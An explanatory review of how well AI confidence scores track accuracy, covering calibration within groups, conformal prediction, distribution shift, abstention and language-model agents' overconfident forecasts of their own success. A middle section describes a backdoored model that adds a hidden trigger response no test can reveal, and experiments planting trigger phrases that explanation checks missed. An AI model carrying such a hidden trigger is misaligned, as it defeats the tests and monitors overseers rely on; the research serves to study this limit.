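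The first test used 10,000 generated points in three clusters. The scores were too high in one cluster, right in the second and too low in the third, but they appeared almost perfectly calibrated in a reliability diagram of all the points together. The estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one on held-out points, although the method had no access to the cluster labels. In a second test, where the error rose and fell in waves, the estimates got worse mainly when the waves were both weak and close together.

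They then studied twelve open language models on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, medical questions and human preferences between two answers. In some of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the models were overconfident nearly everywhere, so few errors cancelled. In 18 of the 48, the calibration error in the worse of the overconfident and underconfident regions exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region held 41% of the test examples on average. For one model on the preference benchmark, the benchmark's own division into helpfulness and harmlessness questions did not reveal the pattern.

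Local corrections based on the field reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions, while isotonic regression and temperature scaling often made scores worse on data that had been well calibrated. In several model families, the unevenness in calibration grew with model size.

These were base models, which had not had the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose them because earlier work suggests that such training can damage calibration and because base models produce a wider range of scores. The figures may therefore differ for the assistants that most people use. The method covers only answers that are right or wrong, and it doesn't name a miscalibrated region for the operator or explain why it is miscalibrated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest using metadata to inspect the regions, and other researchers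 search for failure regions specifically to describe them to people.

### Calibration within named groups

An obvious response to these findings is to test calibration within groups as well. *Multicalibration* requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a specified collection of possibly overlapping groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which proposed it, shows that this is achievable for any collection of large groups, with a predictor only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

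A simple procedure checks the inputs in each group that share a score. If their accuracy differs from the score by more than some tolerance, it shifts their scores by the difference, and it repeats this until no group fails. In the driving example, the procedure lowers the night scores to 0.6 and raises the daylight scores to 0.975. Each shift reduces the Brier score by the share of inputs shifted times the square of the difference. The two shifts reduce it by 0.018 and 0.0045, which add up to exactly the grouping loss.

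This also explains why the procedure ends. The Brier score cannot fall below zero, so only a limited number of shifts can each lower it by a minimum amount. If every shift involves at least 1% of the inputs and a gap of at least 0.05, it lowers the score by at least 0.000025, so there can be at most 40,000 shifts. The argument fails without a minimum size for the sets of inputs.

Somebody has to specify the collection of groups first, and it cannot contain every possible group. One subset of the 1,000 "path clear" images is the 100 on which the system was wrong. Any score above zero is too high for that subset, so calibration on every subset would require knowing each outcome in advance. Multicalibration is feasible because it requires calibration only on groups that somebody can define without looking at the outcomes.

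Multicalibration guarantees nothing about groups that were left out. Vashistha and Farahi multicalibrated three classifiers on the housing data, then tested whether the scores were locally calibrated for household income and race. All three classifiers failed, and the researchers conclude that multicalibration is a weaker property than local calibration.

Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, seek calibration within groups that need not be named. They assume that the population is a mixture of several clusters, each with its own typical features, and make predictions that are calibrated for all plausible ways of dividing the population at once. Finding the clusters first and then calibrating within them works only if the clusters are far enough apart. Their total error after T predictions grows in proportion to the square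 root of T, compared with T to the power 2/3 when the clusters are found first.

This removes the need for a list of conditions, but it still requires an assumption about what the groups look like. The clusters are based on the features of the inputs rather than the system's errors, so a failure that cuts across clusters can go unnoticed. The method also doesn't give an operator a list of conditions, because it never requires choosing one clustering as the right one.

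### Prediction sets with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, instead of one answer with a score. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the common version, split conformal prediction, for numerical predictions such as the fall in a patient's blood pressure after treatment.

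An engineer trains a model on one part of the data and uses it to predict the outcomes in the other part, which has 99 patients. To get a range that contains a new patient's outcome at least 90% of the time, the engineer takes the 90th smallest of the 99 errors, ignoring sign. If that error is 6 mmHg, the range for each new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus 6 mmHg. When a new patient's error is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it is among the 90 smallest with a probability of at least 90%. The argument works for any model and any distribution of patients. It requires only that the new patient comes from the same population as the others, or more exactly that every ordering of the cases is equally likely.

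But this guarantee is also an average. Barber and colleagues point out that a method with 95% coverage, the share of sets that contain the true value, could be wrong for every patient under 25. If those patients are 5% of the total and the method is right for everyone else, it still meets its target.

The group-wise version, Mondrian conformal prediction, computes a separate error limit for each group from that group's own cases, and so is meant to achieve the chosen coverage within each group. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, tested it on 4,591 Americans who had said on a five-point scale how they expected AI to affect the country. They divided the respondents into twelve groups by race and education and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of the data. With a target of 90%, the standard method covered between 90% and 91% of cases overall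 for all four models, but the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups was 13 to 15 percentage points.

For the best model, the group-wise method widened this gap from 13.5 to 14.7 points and made the sets slightly larger. Some groups had very few cases from which to compute their limit, one of them only 32. A compromise that pulled each group's limit toward the overall limit left the gap almost unchanged, at 13.3 points.

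The gap overstates the lasting differences between groups because it averages the largest difference in each split, and small groups differ a good deal by chance. When Rafe and Das first averaged each group's coverage over the 100 splits, coverage under the standard method ranged from 86.7% to 92.3%, a difference of 5.6 points. The increase under the group-wise method was also noisy. Their result is evidence that the guarantee within groups has little practical value for a group with a few dozen cases, though it does not contradict the guarantee, which holds on average over the draw of the calibration cases.

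### Why no guarantee covers every input

Ideally, a guarantee would hold for each individual patient or image, not just for groups. Barber and colleagues explain why this is unattainable without further assumptions. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman proved that if a method guarantees 95% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution of the data, its prediction intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input, unless some exact inputs occur repeatedly.

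Nobody has data on the exact input, because a particular combination of age, history and symptoms, measured precisely enough, has never occurred before. The existing data are compatible with a world in which blood pressure behaves quite differently at that one point, so a method that must be right in every possible world has to allow for any outcome there.

The true chance that an answer is correct is the mean, given the input, of an outcome that is either 0 or 1. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists several proofs that guarantees about such conditional means face the same kind of impossibility, so confidence scores face a similar obstacle.

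Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, without specifying the groups. One crude way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all of the remaining 0.5% of errors fell in a single group of 10%, that group would have an error rate of 5%. But this method gives extremely wide intervals, and Barber and colleagues' main theorem is that no method can do essentially better.

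Restricting the groups does work. Barber and colleagues modify split conformal prediction so that it guarantees coverage only for groups of a certain shape, such as all the patients whose features lie within some distance of a central point. This suits a patient who wants to know how well the method works for similar people rather than for arbitrary groups. They also derive limits on how narrow the intervals can be, which depend on how rich the collection of groups is.

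*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (Zhang and Candès, 2024) describes another relaxation, which gets approximate coverage for individual inputs by assuming that the errors follow a mixture of distributions. Older work assumes that outcomes change smoothly with the features, in which case coverage at each input approaches the target as the dataset grows. For the driving system, this would mean that accuracy changes gradually as the light fades, so images taken at dusk carry some information about images taken slightly later. The assumption would fail if the camera switched modes below a certain brightness, and an engineer who had only daylight and dusk images could not detect the failure.

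## What happens to the score when conditions change

The guarantees of a calibrated score hold for inputs from the same population as the data used to check it. Researchers call a difference between the test data and the data a system receives in use a distribution shift. An operator who knows the accuracy in each tested condition can work out the effect of a shift in advance if only the mix of those conditions changes, but not if a new condition appears, because nobody has measured the accuracy there.

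### A change in the mix

Suppose an operator sends the driving system out on winter evenings, so that darkness rises from 20% to 70% of the images. The system itself doesn't change. It still gives every "path clear" image a score of 0.9, and it is still right on 97.5% of daylight images and 60% of night images. Its accuracy over all images is now

0.3 × 0.975 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.71.

A driver who relies on the score still expects an average loss of 0.5 from driving on, but the actual loss is 1.44, more than the loss of 1 for stopping. A driver who knows the rates for day and night still drives on by day and stops at night, with an average loss of 0.74.

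The operator can also use the rates for each condition to predict the problem. If a share d of the images are dark, accuracy is 0.975 − 0.375d, which falls below the required 0.8 when d passes about 47%. The operator can get d from a clock and a timetable, without labeling any new images. The operator couldn't make this forecast from the score of 0.9 alone, because it doesn't show the mix of conditions that produced it.

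Operators cause many of these changes, because they decide where and when a system runs. A manager pleased with a daytime service may extend it into the evening, and this alone makes the score too high. If the operator instead runs the car only in daylight, the score of 0.9 is too low.

The accuracy rate for each condition is also an average, so it can become wrong when the mix of cases within that condition changes. Suppose that 150 of the 200 night images came from lit streets, where the system was right 70% of the time, and 50 came from unlit roads, where it was right 30% of the time. Its overall accuracy at night is then the 60% given in the competence statement. If an operator sends the car onto unlit country roads at night, accuracy will be 30%, but neither the score nor the statement will reflect the drop.

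### Why a network can be confident about unfamiliar inputs

If it starts to rain, neither the score of 0.9 nor the rates for day and night apply, because they all summarise past outcomes and none of those were in rain. The score now depends on whatever the network computes for wet images. Ideally it would fall along with the accuracy, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this.

The last layer of a typical classifier multiplies the network's features by fixed weights to get the logits. This divides the feature space into one region for each label, with flat boundaries between them. With two labels, the confidence score is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the gap between the two logits. The gap grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, so a gap of 2 gives a score of 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.98 and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997. The formula contains no term for whether any training example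 lay nearby. An unfamiliar input that lands deep inside a region gets a very high score because it is far from the boundary, even if it is just as far from every training example.

Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, proposes to measure an input's distance to the boundary and to the training examples, and to withhold an answer when the input looks ambiguous. He also claims to identify regions that are unknown to a model but where its confidence is guaranteed to be high. The paper is weak support for that claim because it is an unfinished draft that still contains a note to the author that a passage is wrong. The geometric argument above doesn't depend on the claim, but it shows only that high scores are possible far from the training data. Experiments are needed to measure how often real inputs get such scores.

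### Measurements under shift

In an early large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted the ImageNet test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities, and measured the calibration of a network trained on the clean photographs. The median expected calibration error across the distorted test sets was 0.102 with the raw scores, 0.072 with temperature scaling fitted on clean photographs, and 0.032 with the averaged outputs of ten separately trained networks. The error grew with the intensity of the distortion under every method.

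The study also included inputs with no right answer among the labels. Most networks trained on handwritten digits gave high scores to images from a different dataset that contained no digits. Another task was to sort genetic sequences from ten kinds of bacteria, with sequences from sixty unfamiliar kinds mixed in. Even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the cases it scored at 0.9 or higher.

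These networks are now old, and some newer ones behave differently. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compares three recent image classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older designs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the recent models' confidence scores were too low. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the photographs correctly with a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision transformer. On a newly collected set of similar photographs, calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

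Models that start out underconfident can become better calibrated when the data shift, even as their accuracy drops. Hekler and colleagues explain that a shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels the initial underconfidence. How close the models get to calibration depends on how underconfident they were and how large the shift is, so operators can't count on an improvement on one shifted dataset carrying over to the next.

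Models trained on huge collections of images also tend to do better. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) finds that classifiers adapted from such models are substantially better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and attributes this to the earlier training, not to their size. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 3.92 percentage points for a model of images and text on four altered versions of ImageNet, which include sketches and artistic renditions. A correction proposed in the paper reduced the error to 2.03 points. These errors are small, but a model trained on images from all over the web has probably seen plenty of sketches and paintings, so the new test sets are probably less of a shift for it than they were for older networks.

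The result is much worse for satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the output of each of 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Half the encoders were made for satellite or aerial images and most of the others for general photographs. On clean images, the average accuracy was 0.84 and the calibration error was about 0.035. The researchers then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur, graded from 1 to 5.

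| Change to the images | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, grade 3 | Accuracy, grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds and shadow | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Sensor noise | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Motion blur | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The fall in accuracy is unsurprising, since clouds of grade 5 cover the whole image. But the confidence scores did not fall with it. The calibration error under these clouds ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the encoder, almost always because of overconfidence. A buyer could not have used the clean results to pick an encoder that stays well calibrated under clouds. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by calibration on clean images and again under clouds of grade 3, and the agreement between the rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

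They also looked for a cause. The encoders made for satellite images changed their internal representation of an image less when it was clouded or blurred, and they made more than twice as many confident errors on the images whose representation had changed most (14% against 6% of test images). A classifier that receives nearly the same numbers for a clouded image as for a clear one would give both similar scores. This differs from the cause of overconfidence described above, because here the representation of an unfamiliar input stays too close to those of familiar ones. The evidence is a correlation across a small number of encoders, and one satellite encoder whose representations changed little was the least overconfident of all. The clouds were also synthetic, and the encoders were not retrained for the tasks.

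Confidence scores can become less reliable as text changes over time, even when no one corrupts it. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, adapted Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to predict which messages in Telegram channels about the war in Ukraine would be widely forwarded. They adapted it using messages from January 2026 and tested it on later months. After five months, accuracy had fallen from 0.70 to 0.59. Conformal prediction sets built to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so in 88.6% of cases in January but 81.1% by the end, because the guarantee assumes that old and new cases are interchangeable. The share of messages on which a simpler classifier was both confident and wrong on the same task rose from 2% to 9% by May.

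### Two models that no test can tell apart

Shakhovska and colleagues prove that even a more thorough analysis of the test results cannot reveal some of these failures in advance. Their separation theorem covers every quantity computable from the test inputs, the right answers and the model's outputs, including accuracy, calibration error, the Brier score and the coverage of prediction sets.

The proof uses two models that differ in how they treat one input feature. Suppose the driving system's camera has a heater, and a small warning symbol appears in the corner of the image when the heater fails. The heater never failed during testing. Model A ignores the symbol. Model B is identical, except that it adds 8 to the logit for "path clear" whenever the symbol is visible.

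The symbol never appears in testing, so model B adds nothing and its outputs are identical to model A's on every image. Any measure based on those outputs must therefore give both models the same value. That includes measures stricter than calibration, such as grouping loss and calibration within groups.

In use, the heater eventually fails. Model A might then assign a logit of −1, or a 27% chance that the path is clear, to an image of a blocked road that carries the symbol. Model B changes this logit to 7 and reports "path clear" with a score of 0.999. If enough images carry the symbol, model B's accuracy can fall below model A's by any margin up to 50 percentage points. A monitor with only the test results has the same information about both models, so it can do no better than guess which is which.

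Shakhovska and colleagues checked the construction on artificial data, also with an added weight of 8. The two models agreed to within rounding error on every test measure, but in simulated use one was right 82% of the time and the other 41%. The researchers also prove a version in which the feature is almost constant during testing. The models' test results then differ slightly, and the difference shrinks toward zero as the feature varies less.

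The theorem shows that such a pair of models can be built, but not how often ordinary training produces one, as Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge. The underlying idea is also simple, since no test can measure the effect of something that never occurs in it. Their contribution is to identify which measures have this limit, and these include nearly all the measures that developers report.

Most of a competence statement also comes from the test inputs, answers and outputs. "Right on 97.5% of images in daylight" is one example, so models A and B would get the same statement. The exception is the list of conditions nobody has tested. "Nobody has tested the system with a failed heater" is true of both models and useful to the operator, but an engineer has to think of the heater to write it.

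As a remedy, the paper proposes inspecting how a model reaches its outputs, for example by measuring how strongly each input feature influences them and comparing the result with a trusted reference. This would reveal the weight Model B gives to the warning symbol. A customer who has access to a model only through a vendor's interface cannot do this, and would need the vendor or an outside auditor with access to the model's internals to do it. Shakhovska and colleagues use the term "competence envelope" for the operating conditions in which a system's predictions and explanations are both reliable.

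Their own experiments show how hard the remedy is to apply. In one, they planted a rare cue in the simpler Telegram classifier's training messages, so that adding the cue to a message could make the classifier predict that it would spread. At the strongest setting, this worked on 88% of messages, up from 28% without planting, while accuracy on matched validation data rose from 0.73 to 0.89. Their measure of change in the explanations rose from 0.10 to 0.18 but stayed below the 0.20 limit they set for a trustworthy system. When they planted a trigger phrase in the language model's training data, their inspection failed to detect it at all, because they ran it on ordinary messages that never contained the phrase.

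The paper is a preprint from August 2026. It is labeled "Research article" but has no journal name, so its proofs and experiments should be treated as not yet reviewed. The core construction is short enough to check by hand, but the experiments can't be checked that way.

### Two cases outside the laboratory

The best-documented case is Epic's model for scoring patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built the model on records from three health systems. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent check in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's scores were poorly calibrated, and its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised alerts for 18%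 of all stays but missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic, so part of the gap may come from the change in what the model had to predict rather than the change of hospital. The effect is the same for a hospital deciding whether to rely on the alerts. In 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that Epic was revising the model, including its definition of sepsis, and changing its guidance so that hospitals would tune the model to their own patients before using it.

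The evidence for a military case is much thinner. *Defense One* reported in 2021 that an Air Force general had described an experimental program for recognising missiles in sensor images. It did well on images like those it had learned from and badly on images from another sensor with a different viewing angle. He put its accuracy on the second set at perhaps 25%, while the program was about 90% confident. Both figures are an official's recollection at a public event, without published data or a method, so they are only illustrative.

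### Recalibration on local data

The most direct remedy is to collect labelled cases where the system will work and correct the scores there, which is in effect what the revised guidance for the sepsis model recommends. When the mix of cases changes, this takes little data. If the operator labels 100 random images from the winter evenings and the system is right on 71, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, which practically rules out a true accuracy of 90%. An engineer can then replace the score of 0.9 with 0.71.

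The new score is calibrated again but falls below the driver's threshold of 0.8, so the car stops on every image. The average loss is 1, which is better than 1.44 but worse than the 0.74 the driver would get by treating day and night separately. The correction also stops being valid in spring.

Correcting the scores on the original data doesn't help when conditions change, and can make them worse. In experiments by Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on familiar photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. But on heavily distorted photographs it raised EVA's error by 0.018 at the fourth of five grades of distortion and by 0.034 at the fifth, because it removed the underconfidence that had kept the error lower. Lehmann and colleagues found that temperature scaling fitted on clean satellite images barely changed the satellite encoders' error under grade 3 clouds,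 which was 0.403 with the correction and 0.400 without it.

Engineers who have no data from the new conditions can still add other unfamiliar data to the calibration set. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* reports that temperature scaling gave the best average over familiar and shifted data on 6 of 8 datasets when the calibration set also included images of things outside the system's categories. Ensembles also help to some extent. In experiments by Ovadia and colleagues, combining ten networks cut the median error by two thirds. Lehmann and colleagues gained much less by combining five classifiers that shared one encoder, because classifiers that all receive the same misleading numbers tend to make similar predictions. For one encoder, the combination made calibration worse under the heaviest clouds. A Gaussian process, a method that estimates its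 own uncertainty, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy clouds but tripled the calibration error on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

### Detecting a shift without labels

Labels usually arrive late. It takes time to see whether a message spreads, and it may take days to establish whether a patient had sepsis. Meanwhile, an operator can compare incoming inputs with old ones, commonly by training a second classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, there is no detectable shift. The better it does, the larger the shift.

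Shakhovska and colleagues combined this signal with the uncertainty of the predictions and the change in the explanations, and tracked the result over time without labels. The error of the Telegram classifier rose from 0.13 to 0.35 over the months, and the error of a similar classifier for Reddit posts about the climate rose from 0.15 in 2019 to 0.35 in 2023. The rank correlation between the signal and the true error was 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit. Both correlations were calculated from only a few periods. With five yearly values, 0.90 means that one pair of neighbouring years was out of order.

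A shift signal can also show which part of a system to ignore. In another experiment, the same researchers combined a classifier for the text of Reddit posts with one for data about the people who wrote them, then degraded the text. Weighting the two classifiers by confidence gave an error of 0.45, no better than a plain average, because the text classifier remained confident. Weighting them by uncertainty and by how far their inputs had drifted reduced the error to 0.31. In a similar test on a news channel in Kyiv, no weighting helped when the text was damaged, because the other source was too weak to replace it.

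A detected shift is only a reason for caution. The second classifier would detect the change from summer to winter evenings, but it would just as easily detect that the camera's colours had become slightly warmer, which might not affect accuracy.

### Abstaining, and what the plain score is good for

A system can also decline to answer when the risk of error seems high. Shakhovska and colleagues let their classifiers answer only the 70% of inputs with the lowest estimated risk. This reduced the error rate from 0.29 on all Telegram messages to 0.23 on the answered ones, and from 0.32 to 0.27 for Reddit posts. Out of every 100 Telegram messages, the classifier left 30 to somebody else, of which it would have gotten about 13 wrong and 17 right.

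The same logic can also be applied to signals unrelated to the model's confidence. Earlier researchers used satellite radar to assess war damage to 17 bridges near Kyiv and graded the quality of each bridge's pre-attack data. A simple threshold on the radar signal marks ten of the bridges as damaged. Shakhovska and colleagues show that two of those ten have unreliable pre-attack data, and propose sending engineers to those two instead of recording them as damaged. Without inspections, we can't tell whether this made the assessments more accurate, and 17 bridges are too few to serve as more than an example.

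*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared about a dozen ways of ranking a classifier's outputs by their risk of being wrong, which can be used to decide when the classifier should abstain. One was the ordinary confidence score, or softmax score. The comparison covered six image datasets and several kinds of shift, and measured the error rate among answered cases, averaged over all possible thresholds for abstaining. None of the more elaborate methods beat the softmax score across the realistic range of failures.

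The exceptions were inputs from categories outside the system's labels. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did best when the inputs were very different from the training images, such as photographs of house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Their advantage mostly disappeared when the new categories resembled the old ones.

This result favours the plain score, and it doesn't require calibration, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Jaeger and colleagues argue that researchers should treat ranking and calibration as separate tasks for this reason. They also found that computers often round very high softmax scores to exactly 1, which erases the order among them. For one accurate network, the chance that a right answer ranked above a wrong one was 86%, and storing the numbers more precisely raised it to 95%.

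A confidence score can be the best available way to rank cases and still rank them poorly. On tissue slides from hospitals that had supplied the training data, the softmax score of a standard network gave an average error of 0.010 among the answered cases. On slides from a new hospital, the average error was 0.143. The other methods ranged from 0.132 to 0.282 there, so the softmax score was close to the best, but all the methods did poorly.

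Lehmann and colleagues found that the absolute benefit of abstaining disappears under strong shifts. On clean satellite images, dropping the 10% of predictions with the lowest scores raised the accuracy of the rest, but this gain shrank to nothing as the clouds thickened. They suggest basing abstention on the network's internal representation instead. Jaeger and colleagues had already tested one such method, which measures how far an input's representation is from those of the training examples, and on distorted images it generally did worse than the softmax score. The two studies used different images and networks, so this result doesn't rule out the idea, but an operator shouldn't assume that a signal from inside the network will work where the score fails.

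Even if the scores still rank answers well after conditions change, the operator has to choose the score below which the system stops answering. A threshold of 0.8 that kept errors acceptable on the old data may let far too many through on the new data. Finding a suitable threshold requires labelled cases from the new conditions, and none exist when a condition has only just appeared.

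## From single predictions to whole tasks

Operators usually assign a machine a whole task, such as a trip, a night shift or a software repair, which takes many predictions. Even if every confidence score is calibrated and conditions match those in testing, the scores don't determine how often whole tasks succeed, because that also depends on whether the errors are concentrated in a few tasks or spread over many.

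### A trip that needs 20 correct calls

Suppose the driving system has to judge the road 20 times on each trip, and a trip succeeds only if all 20 "path clear" calls are right. Each call has a score of 0.9. An operator who treats the errors as independent multiplies the scores and estimates the chance of a successful trip at 0.9^20, or about 12%.

Now suppose each trip takes place entirely by day or entirely at night, 80% of trips are by day, and errors are otherwise independent. The system is right on 97.5% of calls by day and 60% at night, as before. A day trip succeeds with probability 0.975^20, or 60%, and a night trip with probability 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. Over all trips the success rate is 48%, four times the first estimate.

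Other patterns of error push the rate further in both directions:

| How the errors fall | Calls that are right | Trips that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two wrong calls on every trip | 90% | 0% |
| Independently | 90% | 12% |
| Each trip wholly in daylight or in darkness | 90% | 48% |
| One trip in ten wrong on every call | 90% | 90% |

The score of 0.9 is calibrated in every row. A trip succeeds only if the first call is correct, so the success rate can't exceed 90%, but any lower rate is consistent with the score.

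Even a correct overall success rate can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a manager gains 1 from a successful trip and loses 1 from a failed one, so a trip is worth running if its chance of success is above 50%. A manager who knows only the overall rate of 48% would cancel every trip, while one who knows the rates by condition would run the daylight trips, at an average gain of about 0.2 each.

When errors tend to occur together, each outcome is evidence about the next one. If someone discovers that one call on a trip was wrong, the chance that the trip is at night rises from 20% to 80%. This lowers the chance that the next call is right from 90% to 67.5%, but the score on that call is still 0.9.

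### Predicting outcomes together

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes marginal predictions, which concern one outcome at a time, from joint predictions, which give a probability to every combination of several outcomes. It compares two forecasters of a coin. The first believes the coin lands heads two thirds of the time, independently on each toss. The second believes it always lands the same way, with a two-thirds chance that this is heads. Both give tails a one-third chance on the next toss, but for ten tails in a row the first gives a chance of about 1 in 59,000 and the second gives one third.

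Separate probabilities for each outcome can mislead anyone whose reward depends on several outcomes. Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two films to a customer of unknown taste, hoping the customer enjoys at least one. Half of customers are almost certain to enjoy film A and dislike film B, and the other half are the reverse. Films C and D appeal moderately to both groups, and the average customer enjoys each with probability 0.62, compared with 0.5 for A and for B. A service that picks the films with the highest separate probabilities recommends C and D, and the customer dislikes both more than 10% of the time. If it recommends A and B instead, the customer almost always enjoys one of them.

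Their general result covers any decision whose reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on a given set of outcomes. If someone picks the action that looks best under a system's joint prediction of those outcomes, their expected reward is at most √(2d) below the best anyone could achieve from the same training data. Here d is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the system's joint prediction is from the ideal one. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two predictions give to what actually happens, and it is zero if they are identical. If d is 0.005, the shortfall in expected reward is at most 0.1.

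The same inequality applies to the trips, taking as the ideal the best prediction for someone who sees only the scores. For a single call, 0.9 is exactly right, so d is zero. For 20 calls, an operator who assumes independence has a d of about 1.45, and the limit on the loss is 1.7. Rewards only run from 0 to 1, so that limit guarantees nothing. A large d doesn't prove that the decision will be bad, but calibrated scores for single calls no longer rule that out.

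Joint predictions matter more when choices determine what a person learns. In another example from Wen and colleagues, someone chooses repeatedly among several options. All but one are known to pay off half the time. The last one pays off either always or never, with equal probability. Every option has a 50% chance of paying off on the next try, so the marginal predictions are identical. The best plan is to try the last option once and keep choosing it if it pays off, but the marginal predictions alone are not enough to find this plan.

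For repeated choices among K options that either pay or don't, Wen and colleagues prove a guarantee for a method that imagines outcomes from the joint prediction and picks the option that looks best in light of them. Over T rounds, its total expected shortfall compared with always choosing the best option is at most

√(½ K T log K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) T.

This guarantee holds if the joint predictions for τ steps ahead stay within a divergence of ε from the ideal in every round. The first term grows more slowly than T, so its share per round approaches zero. The others shrink only if the predictions reach further ahead and become more accurate. With ten options, bringing the middle term down to 0.1 per round requires predictions 5,000 steps ahead, so the guarantee is of little direct use in practice. Wen and colleagues conjecture that similar results hold for more practical algorithms and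 more complex problems.

Researchers disagree about how much joint predictions add in practice. Wen and colleagues mention a 2021 paper by Wang and others which holds that scores for marginal predictions almost entirely determine the scores for joint ones. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), which presents a benchmark on artificial data, supports the opposite view. It reports clear differences between methods once they were scored on ten outcomes at a time. Artificial data can't settle how often real systems differ in this way.

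In the driving example, the errors cluster for a reason the operator can see. An operator who knows that a trip will be at night can use the night rate instead of a joint prediction from the system, provided that errors at night are independent. Independence needs checking too. A dirty lens could spoil every call on a daylight trip, and the 60% would then be wrong even though the 97.5% was right. The most direct check is to count how many whole trips succeed. With 100 daylight trips, the standard error of a 60% success rate is about five percentage points. Some robot builders simulate a mission many times beforehand for the same purpose.

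### Language models' forecasts of their own success

Multiplying scores is even less promising for an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by taking actions such as searching files, editing code and running tests. This is because an agent can undo a mistake, and several actions may be right at the same point. Researchers therefore ask the model for a single probability that the whole task will succeed. This forecast can be calibrated or miscalibrated like any other score.

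Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, collected such forecasts from ten OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models worked on 499 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, taking up to 70 actions per problem and giving a new forecast after each action. All ten overestimated their success. The researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the models worked, but only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident.

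Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUC after finishing the work than after their first action. AUC measures how well the forecasts ranked solved tasks above failed ones. The Sonnet models' AUC improved at first but then fell below its starting value, because their forecasts rose quickly on tasks they would solve, while their forecasts on tasks they would fail gradually caught up. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

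In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. Accepting every job would therefore have earned nothing on average, and perfect foresight would have earned 50 cents per offer. The models' choices were consistent with their forecasts of success, but the forecasts were too high. By the ninth job, the Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 were earning much more than at the start. Most of the gain came from declining more jobs, and the models' ability to tell which jobs they could do improved only slightly.

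Researchers also differ in how much they let the model see before it forecasts. *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and large models on command-line tasks, gives the model only the instructions and averages five forecasts per task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, let the model read the code but not run or change it. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across four files. One copy of a model did the work, and other copies forecast its success before it started, at three points along the way, and after seeing the finished work.

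| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast a quarter of the way through | Forecast three quarters through | Forecast on finished work | AUC before start | AUC on finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and most of these figures are close to that. Forecasts made before the start, with less information, did slightly better for all three models. The differences are too small to be significant with 100 tasks, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewing model's confidence. In one case, a copy of the model correctly identified the main difficulty in advance and gave a 45% chance of success, while a copy that saw the finished but incorrect work gave 82%.

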